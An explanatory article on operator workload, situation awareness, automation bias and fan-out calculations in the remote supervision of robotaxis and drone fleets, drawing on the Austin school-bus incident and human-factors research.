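# Operator workload and situation awareness in the supervision of autonomous systems, from one vehicle to interdependent fleets

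## What operators of autonomous systems do, and what workload and situation awareness mean

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the automation handles moment-to-moment control. Robotaxis, delivery drones and military unmanned vehicles all work this way to some degree. Because these machines mostly run themselves, their owners can assign several, or several dozen, to one person. How many that person can supervise safely depends largely on workload and situation awareness, two concepts from human factors, the study of how people perform with machines.

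Remote assistance operators at the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai described their tasks in KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. An hour made up of those tasks might go as follows, with the operator never steering or braking. A sensor in one car detects an unfastened seat belt, and the operator calls the passenger. She then contacts another rider about earphones left behind after a trip. A third car reaches a temporary road closure where a traffic officer is turning vehicles away, so she reviews the scene and advises another route, which the car plans and drives by itself. Another car detects an ambulance behind it and proposes to move aside, and she checks whether the plan is sensible.

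Other hours are busy. When hail fell on Beijing in September 2025, the cars caught in it pulled over on their own. Such a safe stop is a minimal risk condition, the state an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue. One operator, identified by KrASIA under the pseudonym Yu Fei, spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. Yu described the work as "tense and incredibly busy".

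### Control, assistance, monitoring and command

People often confuse remote assistance with remote driving, or direct control, in which the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical 2026 investigation of seven companies by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla said its remote staff can do this at up to 10 miles per hour. Nearly all the other companies said that their staff do not drive the cars.

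In remote assistance, a person gives advice or confirmation from a distance to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches a construction site with oddly placed cones and sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents answer such requests, and the driving system can use or reject their answers. Agents do not watch the cars between requests, so when a question arrives, they have not seen the last few minutes of that car's trip.

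Monitoring with a right to intervene is a different job, since the operator watches before anything has gone wrong. Motional, another robotaxi company, describes a command center in Las Vegas where a person monitors the ride and makes sure the vehicle operates as expected. Finally, an operator may command a fleet by giving it goals while software controls the individual machines. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed reality headset display for drones that inspect buildings. The operator marks the surfaces to inspect, starts the mission and can recall the whole fleet. The operator can also take manual control of one drone while the others fly on autonomously, so one person may switch from command to piloting and back within minutes.

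The boundaries are less firm in practice than on paper. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Advice alone can also decide what a car does. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary release by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published the release.

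The companies stress that their software remains responsible for the driving. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman objects to company letters implying that the remote operator therefore has no safety responsibility. The Austin incident supports this objection. The software could have rejected the operator's answer, but it had requested help because it could not resolve the question itself, which made a wrong answer hard to detect.

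All of these jobs except continuous direct control are forms of supervisory control. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, take the supervisor's roles from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning the task, teaching (instructing) the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. A similar list by Sheridan, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, includes diagnosing problems as a separate function. At a robotaxi desk, most of the planning and teaching happened long before the shift began, which leaves the operator with diagnosis and intervention. But Chen and colleagues point out that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the task was planned and the machine was taught.

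### Which stages the machine performs

It is not enough to call a system "autonomous", because automation can take over some parts of a task and leave others to the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages that follow the way people process information:

1. Information acquisition, or sensing what is there.
2. Information analysis, or working out what it means.
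3. Decision and action selection.
4. Action implementation.

A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. In Austin the car's sensors acquired the information, and the car selected and carried out the maneuver. The human did one part of stage 2, judging what the object ahead was.

The three researchers also set out ten levels for decision and action selection, which Chen and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person as necessary, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The Pony.ai car that proposes to make way for an ambulance is at level 5 or 6, depending on whether it waits for the operator's approval. This matters for staffing because, if a busy operator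 does not respond, the car waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

The degree of automation is how much of the four stages the machine performs and how independently it does so. A higher degree is not always better for the operator. Chen and colleagues warn that at level 10 the supervisor's role becomes a vigilance task, which can lead to complacency and errors. People who only watch may also take over slowly or badly when they have to, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

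### Workload

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens distinguishes demand below capacity, which leaves the operator something in reserve for the unexpected, from demand above capacity, which causes performance to break down. Researchers call the boundary the "red line". Overload is demand above what the operator can meet in time. Underload is demand so low that attention lapses, and Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that it can harm performance at least as much as overload.

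Workload depends on both the task and the person, so the same work can load people differently. A narrow-road turnaround that a veteran operator handles by habit may take up most of a beginner's attention. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Psychological Aspects* defines underload, fitting load and overload by how well the task matches the person. Pony.ai seems to plan for differences in experience, since its new operators train for about a month and then typically work for six months under the one-on-one supervision of an experienced colleague.

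Workload also depends on which tasks coincide. In Wickens's multiple resource theory, the mind has several partly separate pools of capacity, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same one. The pools differ by stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding), by code (verbal or spatial), by sense (hearing or sight) and, within sight, by channel (focal vision for reading and recognizing things, ambient vision for orientation and movement). In a simple version of the model, each task scores 0 to 2 for difficulty, and each dimension on which the two tasks overlap adds 1, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose an operator studies a difficult camera view (2) during an easy phone call with a passenger (1). Counting only what the operator has to take in, both tasks need perception and thought, which adds 1 and gives 4. If the passenger sends text messages instead, the tasks also compete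 for sight and for focal vision, and the total is 6. In a driving simulator, the model accounted for 98% of the variance across conditions in how much a second task disturbed responses to hazards, and 92% for the second task itself. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the other. Wickens cautions that the model is for comparing designs and cannot determine whether a given level of performance is acceptable.

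The idea that both too little and too much load are harmful is often drawn as an inverted U, with performance best somewhere in the middle. The curve goes back to work by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson in 1908. It usually describes the effect of arousal, meaning how physiologically activated a person is, which is related to workload but not the same. The National Research Council's *Stress and Cognitive Workload* argues that the theory can explain almost any pattern of results after the event, but is little help to a designer who needs to know how people will react under specific conditions. For example, if an operator performs badly with eight vehicles, the curve allows either explanation, that the load was too high or that it was too low.

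Nobody has measured a general red line, which would solve this problem. Wickens lists the lack of a single scale for demand among the open challenges, and Young, Brookhuis and colleagues (2015), in *State Of Science*, still listed quantifying red lines as a challenge for applied research. Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, finds no real consensus on how to define mental workload, although researchers broadly agree that it has several dimensions and agree on the main ways to measure it. The inverted U is therefore a fair reason to worry about both very low and very high workload, but it can't reliably show how many vehicles an operator should supervise.

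### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is going on, and an operator may lack it even with plenty of capacity left. The usual definition comes from a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarizes the definition's three levels as the perception of elements in the environment, the comprehension of their meaning and the projection of their likely future status.

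In a failure at the first level, the operator does not take in something that is there. The Austin school bus is a plausible example. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, but the agent answered that it was not a school bus with active signals. The reason is unknown. Senator Markey's office raised the possibility that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Waymo puts its median one-way delay for US centers at about 150 milliseconds, which is far too short to explain the error, since several cars had already passed the bus before the agent replied. But the connection could have been much slower than the median at that moment. The agent may also have seen the lights and misunderstood them, which would be a failure of comprehension.

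The other two levels are easier to illustrate with a NASA experiment on drone delivery, which Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, describe. Each pilot supervised 12 simulated drones over San Diego and had to route some of them around airspace that had suddenly closed. In some trials the software proposed new routes, but its proposals took no account of high terrain. A pilot who saw the amber dashes that marked a terrain conflict, and accepted the route without grasping that it led into a hillside, would have failed at comprehension. Projection would fail if the pilot understood the present picture perfectly well and sent a drone down a detour that another drone was due to enter a minute later. (Both errors are hypothetical. The experiment concerned workload.)

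Workload and situation awareness can change independently. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults but was occasionally wrong. The aid improved both diagnosis and performance on a secondary task, answering communications, which normally indicates that the main task leaves more capacity free. Yet about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid gave one. This is only indirect evidence of poor awareness, but people who understood the fault well would be unlikely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The Beijing hailstorm seems to be the opposite case, with high workload and good awareness. Yu described her workload as very high, and the work consisted of finding out the state of each car and passenger. However, the evidence is a single interview, and nobody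 tested what Yu knew at the time.

Workload and awareness are not fully independent, because maintaining awareness takes effort. The central thesis of *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* is that keeping track of an automated aircraft requires active attention and inference, and should be counted as part of the crew's workload. Awareness is therefore likely to suffer when demand approaches capacity. Xu and colleagues saw this with six professional pilots, who maintained awareness while supervising 5 to 10 simulated drones. With larger fleets, their workload rose and they turned to reacting to alerts. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, but the pattern is what one would expect. A low workload score is not sufficient evidence of safe supervision to justify a staffing decision.

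### One operator, shared fleets and systems of systems

A staffing ratio expresses the number of operators relative to the number of systems. The notation 1:N means one operator for N systems, so each pilot in the NASA experiment worked at 1:12. The notation m:N means a team of m operators for a fleet of N. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or 70:3,000. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but it differs from 1:43 because no agent has 43 cars of their own, and a request can go to a colleague if one agent is busy. The ratio also doesn't measure how hard anyone works. Working that out would require knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey's office. Fan-out is the number of systems that one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, and it may differ from the number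 that a company assigns.

A fleet rarely operates alone, though both notations treat it as if it did. A system of systems is a set of separately run systems that depend on one another and together behave in ways that none does alone. In the 1990s, the systems engineer Mark Maier proposed two criteria for distinguishing such a set from an ordinary complicated system. The first is operational independence, which means that each component could do useful work if detached from the rest. The second is managerial independence, which means that the components have their own owners, who actually run them separately and for their own purposes.

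A city's robotaxis, traffic signals, mobile network and emergency services together form a system of systems under Maier's criteria. Without robotaxis, the signals would still direct human drivers and the network would still carry telephone calls. Fire engines operated before robotaxis or mobile apps existed. A transport department, a telecommunications company, a robotaxi operator and a fire service each manage their own part, and none can give the others orders about upgrades or staffing. A single company's robotaxis are not a system of systems, however many there are, because they have one manager.

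The distinction matters to the operator because a system may depend on others under separate management. Robotaxis need the mobile network to reach remote assistance, and they need working traffic signals or some way to cope without them. If the signals fail across a district, many cars may request help within the same few minutes, and a car that stops to wait may block a fire engine. This is common-cause demand, in which requests arrive together because one event affects many systems. The NASA experiment included a small-scale example, in which each airspace closure affected two or four of a pilot's 12 drones at once. Chandarana and colleagues give a local fire department restriction as an example of what might cause a closure. The fire department would impose it for its own reasons, without considering the drone pilot's workload.

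## Finding out what work is left for the operator after automation

Automation removes some tasks from a job, changes others and creates new ones. A company that moves a pilot from flying one drone to supervising four therefore has to compare the two jobs task by task to find out what work she will have.

The analyst first lists every task in the job as people do it now, including the ones that nobody wrote down, such as listening for a change in motor noise. A second list covers the job after automation. Sheridan's five supervisory roles (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning) are a useful checklist here, since someone who starts from the old job can easily forget that a person must now instruct the machine and watch it. For each new or changed task, the analyst then records four things:

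1. The trigger, meaning whatever tells the operator that the task needs doing.
2. The information the operator needs.
3. The time allowed before the outcome gets worse.
4. The cost of an error, in both directions if the two possible mistakes have different consequences.

### One drone pilot becomes the supervisor of four

Suppose a pilot inspects power lines with a drone she flies by hand. Her employer replaces it with four drones that follow planned routes and propose a detour when something blocks the way. The table lists her main tasks after the change. The entries are illustrative, and a real analysis would take the times from the drones' speed, battery and surroundings.

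| Task after automation | In the old job | Trigger | Information needed | Time allowed | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the flight plans | Planned one flight | Start of mission | Terrain, airspace, weather, spacing of routes | Minutes | One mistake may affect all four flights |
| Notice a drone that is drifting or stuck | Noticed it while steering | Often none | Progress of each drone against its plan | Until the battery reserve runs out | Forced landing or lost drone |
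| Accept or reject a detour | Chose the route herself | Alert | Terrain and traffic on the new route | 40 seconds | Collision if she accepts a bad detour, delay if she rejects a good one |
| Take over by hand | Was already flying | Alarm | Height, speed, wind, recent behavior | Seconds | Crash |
| Catch up on the other three drones | Did not exist | End of the takeover | What changed in the meantime | Unknown | A second problem goes unnoticed |

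The 40-second limit applies to a drone that flies at 15 meters per second and is 600 meters from closed airspace when the alert appears. If the pilot needs 25 seconds to judge a detour, she has 15 seconds to spare. But if the same closure affects two drones at equal distances, she finishes the second judgment after 50 seconds, ten seconds too late. The analyst should therefore also mark which tasks can occur at the same time.

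Automation has removed steering, which took up most of the old job. Steering also gave the pilot information at no extra effort, because a pilot holding a drone against the wind knows how strong the wind is. She still needs that information for a takeover, but now she has only seconds to collect it. That row of the table is probably unworkable, and the designer should change it, for instance by making a faulty drone hover or land by itself. With the drifting drone, the pilot has time to act but no signal to do so, so the designer should add an alarm.

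Time limits also affect how people decide. Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the available cues. An operator who can answer within 40 seconds may do so by skipping a check she needs to answer correctly.

### Rare interventions and fading skill

In the table, automation removes the easy, continuous work and leaves the hard, occasional work. Bainbridge (1983) described the same pattern in *Ironies of Automation*, mostly in chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designers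 may have given little thought to supporting them.

Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the timing and size of control movements. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. She then has to correct her own corrections, which adds to her workload, and she can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or she has misjudged the control. She usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual even though hers has declined.

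Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall more easily what they use often. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the process by running it manually, and that later generations would lack this experience. Drone fleets could face the same problem. Their first supervisors are likely to be former pilots, and the results of a trial with them may be a poor guide to how successors who have never flown by hand would perform.

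The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. According to Bainbridge, manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must intervene at once has to act on minimal information. A remote assistant who joins a robotaxi's trip partway through has the same problem, although a stopped car allows more time than a failing drone.

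Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process fails and how costly it is to stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If it develops more slowly, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced until they no longer need to think about them. She suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses.

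Her paper supports its argument with examples and earlier studies, but does not measure how fast skill fades. She adds the qualification that operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. A robotaxi assistant who answers questions about cones all day will stay good at them, but may get little practice with a fire or a flooded underpass. As the software improves, the easy questions will disappear first.

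### Long watches

People monitor poorly when very little happens, even though monitoring looks like the simple part of the job. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiments of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of them after the first half hour.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that an automatic alarm must do it. Her conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence, since Mackworth's volunteers continued to detect most of the signals. The difference may not matter much for safety, because a supervisor who catches three faults in four is a poor final safeguard,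 and real faults can be far rarer than Mackworth's signals.

Alarms help with this, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. A traditional answer is to require operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a drone's autopilot applies more and more correction to offset a weakening motor, the flight path looks normal until the autopilot reaches its limit. The pilot of a single drone might feel the change in the controls. A supervisor of four would need a display that shows how much the autopilot is correcting as well as where each drone is.

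### When the machine also chooses

Besides losing skill and vigilance, people may take over badly because they understand a situation less well when a machine makes the choices. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this explanation in 1995. Their participants carried out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's reasoning. The five conditions ranged from fully manual to fully automated. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from active to passive processing of information.

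In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined this experiment with 17 others in a meta-analysis. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower result) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher result).

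In Endsley and Kiris, tau was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness, and 0 for subjective workload. Participants in the more automated conditions knew less about the situation but did not find the work any easier.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
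| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, then, more automation helps operators while it works but hurts their performance when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Workload fell with more automation in six of the experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. One of the two was a follow-up by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which awareness also rose with the degree of automation (tau of +0.60), so the same line of research has produced opposite results on awareness with different tasks. Tau measures how consistent the direction of an effect is, not its size, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that performance drops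 by a third.

The finding with the clearest consequences for design is that when automation goes from analyzing information to selecting actions, routine performance tends to improve but performance after a breakdown tends to worsen. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control is a serious concern. For the drone pilot, this would favor software that shows her the closed airspace and the terrain and lets her choose the detour.

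However, the −0.90 has a narrow basis, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), places the boundary at a different point from the meta-analysis. Manual control improved with practice both in the group whose aid had only diagnosed faults and in the group whose aid had also recommended actions. It got slightly worse only in the group whose aid had carried out the actions as well. The evidence supports the general direction of the lumberjack effect well, but doesn't establish exactly where the steepest drop occurs.

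### The nuclear plant results

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect would hold outside the laboratory. They tested it with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and reported in 2020 that the expected trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect.

Both sides could be right about the situations they studied. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, the participants were students, who typically learn a simulated task in a few hours and have few other resources when the automation stops. A licensed operator has written procedures, colleagues in the same room and years of plant knowledge. The crew of a large plant also has other work that keeps them involved, even if one function is highly automated. And a partial failure of the automation is easier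 to handle than the complete breakdown in many laboratory studies.

Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of expertise, but only three of their experiments used experts, which is too few to exclude one. An experiment by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman with professional air traffic controllers found no effect of the degree of automation on any measure, which fits the nuclear result. An experiment that would settle the matter would test both novices and professionals in one realistic simulator, vary only the degree of automation, and end with a complete and unexpected breakdown after a long reliable period. It would also need enough crews to detect a moderate effect, because a null result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect.

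Until then, someone planning a drone operation has to ask whether its supervisors are more like the students or the nuclear crew. A supervisor who works alone after a month of training is closer to the students, while a former pilot with colleagues beside her is closer to the nuclear crew, at least until her flying skills fade.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation can also fail by giving bad advice while appearing to work normally. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

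The Berlin experiment shows how commission errors happen. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Fourteen students diagnosed faults unaided, and three other groups of 14 each used one of the three aids. All the students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid was then right 18 times in a row. On the next fault it was wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

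Of the 18 students who missed the error, seven had skipped the check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover it. Those 11 either saw the contradiction and discounted it or looked at the readings without taking them in. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. This pattern fits approval by habit, in which a person goes through all the steps of a check without really checking. A computer log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that she verified anything.

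Students checked the diagnosis less completely when checking took more effort. They opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed 91% of the necessary steps for the most complex ones, which also required them to try out control actions. The group whose aid did everything after a single confirmation skipped the most steps on these complex faults. However, this group did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often than the others (5 students of 14, against 6 and 7), so the experiment does not show that a higher degree of automation makes people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

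Other research suggests that professional experience is not enough to protect operators from automation errors. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially when the aid recommended what to do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports another simulator trial, in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

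Advice can still help operators, even if they sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis. In the Berlin experiment, aided students diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, against about 91% for the unaided group. If 43% of people accept a wrong diagnosis, the aid still improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses are wrong. This calculation is rough because people would probably become more careful after the first few errors, and because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. The table needs a column for the consequences of errors, since a rare error that causes a crash can outweigh many small improvements.

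Experiencing failures of an automated aid seems to help people rely on it less uncritically. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more than a period of reliable operation did, and earlier studies by the Berlin group found less uncritical reliance among people who had seen the aid fail during training. Such failures should be introduced in training, not in a working system. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a working system if its failure rate is raised to keep them alert. She also cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

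### Missing what the machine does not flag

Omission errors are harder to guard against because the operator has no advice to question. She has to notice the problem by herself, and where she looks depends partly on what the machines are doing.

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded where people look when they watch two robots at once. Twelve participants with no special experience each watched eight minutes of recorded video, with three camera views per robot, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The robots were doing household jobs or searching a hallway for a missing person. The researchers compared how often people's gaze moved to a robot doing each activity with how much of the session that activity took up. Relative to the time each activity took, participants looked more often at robots doing precise work with the gripper and less often at robots that were idle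 or only driving.

Paying less attention to a stopped robot is reasonable for a viewer but risky for a supervisor, because the robot may need help. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. Participants' agreement about which actions drew their gaze was low overall (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it was between 0.54 and 0.70 among people who watched the same kind of scene.

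These results are exploratory. The participants had no faults to find, saw different pairs of videos and had to talk aloud to the robots, and the talking may have changed where they looked. Still, a designer who relies on people to spot a stationary drone among three moving ones should test whether they do. Adding an alarm for lack of progress would take less work.

### The Austin school bus

The four questions from the task analysis show what was unusual about the Austin case, in which a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. The trigger was a direct question from the car, and the information needed was whether the bus's signals were active. There was little time pressure, because the car had already stopped and had no passengers. But the two possible errors had very unequal consequences. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car until someone corrected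 it, while the assistant's wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was picking up children.

In this case the software acted on a person's mistake, which is not automation bias in the usual sense. The car had stopped correctly, and its question, as the NTSB quotes it, did not suggest an answer. This matters because every company that answered Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry said that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The Austin car had sent the question because its software could not determine the answer, and it did not reject the wrong one.

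The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the number of other requests the agent was handling, so it would be wrong to cite the case as an example of overload. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but four other vehicles drove past the bus before the agent replied, which could have made the scene look like normal traffic to the agent. A fifth followed the Waymo car.

The Austin school district documented 19 such school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo said that it had updated the software of all affected cars by mid-November 2025. Most of the incidents happened after the update, so on November 9, 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. The number of incidents that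 involved a remote assistant is not public. If a car's software wrongly determines that it may pass and sends no request for help, the remote assistant has nothing to respond to and cannot prevent the violation, however skilled or attentive they are.

Waymo says in its defense that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, adds that none of the incidents led to a collision and that the company is confident its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the Austin district. Waymo's cars may do better, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were not Waymo's. But a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter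 for both groups. That comparison still would not show whether the remote assistance task was well designed, which depends on how often agents answer such questions wrongly and what happens when they do.

A wrong "No" can do more harm than a wrong "Yes", so the car could keep waiting if one agent answers "Yes" but move only if a second agent also answers "No". The second agent should not see the first one's answer, since people asked to confirm a conclusion may approve it by habit. This would make some cars wait longer and add to the agents' workload, so the company would have to reserve the second check for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

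## Calculating how many systems one operator can handle

A task analysis shows what an operator has to do for each system, but not how many systems she can handle. The usual starting point for estimating that number is fan-out, which depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level.

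Suppose that each drone in a fleet can fly for 180 seconds before it needs attention, and that the operator then needs 20 seconds to deal with it. Once she has finished with one drone, she has 180 seconds until it needs her again, which is enough for nine interactions with other drones. Together with the original drone, this makes ten:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 180/20 + 1 = 10

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) derive the formula this way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. An operator with ten drones has no free time, because ten 20-second interactions fill the whole 200-second cycle. Ten is therefore the maximum, and a planner who treats it as a target leaves the operator no spare time to handle problems.

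Small differences in definition can greatly change the answer. Xu and colleagues mention a version of fan-out that uses activity time in place of neglect time. Nickerson and Skiena (2005) explain in *Attention and Communication* that activity time is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command, whereas neglect time is how long people can trust it without supervision. A drone on a ten-minute leg may need no command for 600 seconds, but if someone has to check on it every three minutes, its neglect time is 180 seconds. Using 600 instead of 180 in the formula would give 31 drones instead of 10.

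The kind of intervention matters just as much. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. If the operator in the example had to spend that long steering each drone out of trouble, her fan-out would fall from 10 to 2.

### Measuring neglect time and interaction time

An operator with a single robot has nothing else to do and may attend to it constantly, so watching her does not reveal the robot's neglect time. Crandall and colleagues solved this with a secondary task that takes people away from the robot for a set period. In their main experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. Each student worked with a robot for as long as she liked and clicked a button when she had finished. The software then kept her away from that robot for 5 to 60 seconds, depending partly on the type of control. Meanwhile, she guided another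 robot or did two-digit sums.

The researchers scored a robot's performance from moment to moment as its progress toward the goal, divided by the progress it would have made at top speed on the shortest route. From these scores they got two curves, one showing how performance falls while the robot is on its own and the other showing how it recovers once the operator returns. The analyst chooses the lowest acceptable performance and reads the neglect time from the first curve. The interaction time is the average time people spent on a robot that had been alone for that long.

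Fan-out therefore depends on the lowest level of performance the analyst will accept. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following a series of waypoints still performed at about 40% of its capacity, while one that took instructions for one intersection at a time had fallen to almost zero. A company that accepts 30% of capacity will calculate a longer neglect time, and usually a larger fan-out, than a company that requires 60% from the same robots, so a published fan-out is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

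Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, since clutter and side turnings make navigation harder for a robot. Crandall and colleagues repeated the measurement with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight people played Tetris as the secondary task. The waypoint robot again coped better with neglect, but its peak performance was lower than that of the robot that took one instruction at a time. The researchers attributed much of the difference from the simulator results to the real robot's imprecise estimate of its own position. They also advise measuring with operators who have the same skills as those who will do the job.

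Even then the numbers are rough. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo say that calculating both times is very noisy in practice. They also note that the model assumes the operator returns to a robot exactly when its performance reaches the lower limit and leaves exactly when it reaches the upper one. Real operators get distracted or stay with a robot a little longer to be sure, which reduces the number they can handle.

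### Adding the time that systems wait

A drone that needs help may have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait to the formula. They distinguish waiting time in the queue (WTQ), when the operator is busy with another vehicle, from waiting time caused by a loss of situation awareness (WTSA), when the operator has not realized that the vehicle needs her. The total waiting time, WT, is the sum of all such waits:

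WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

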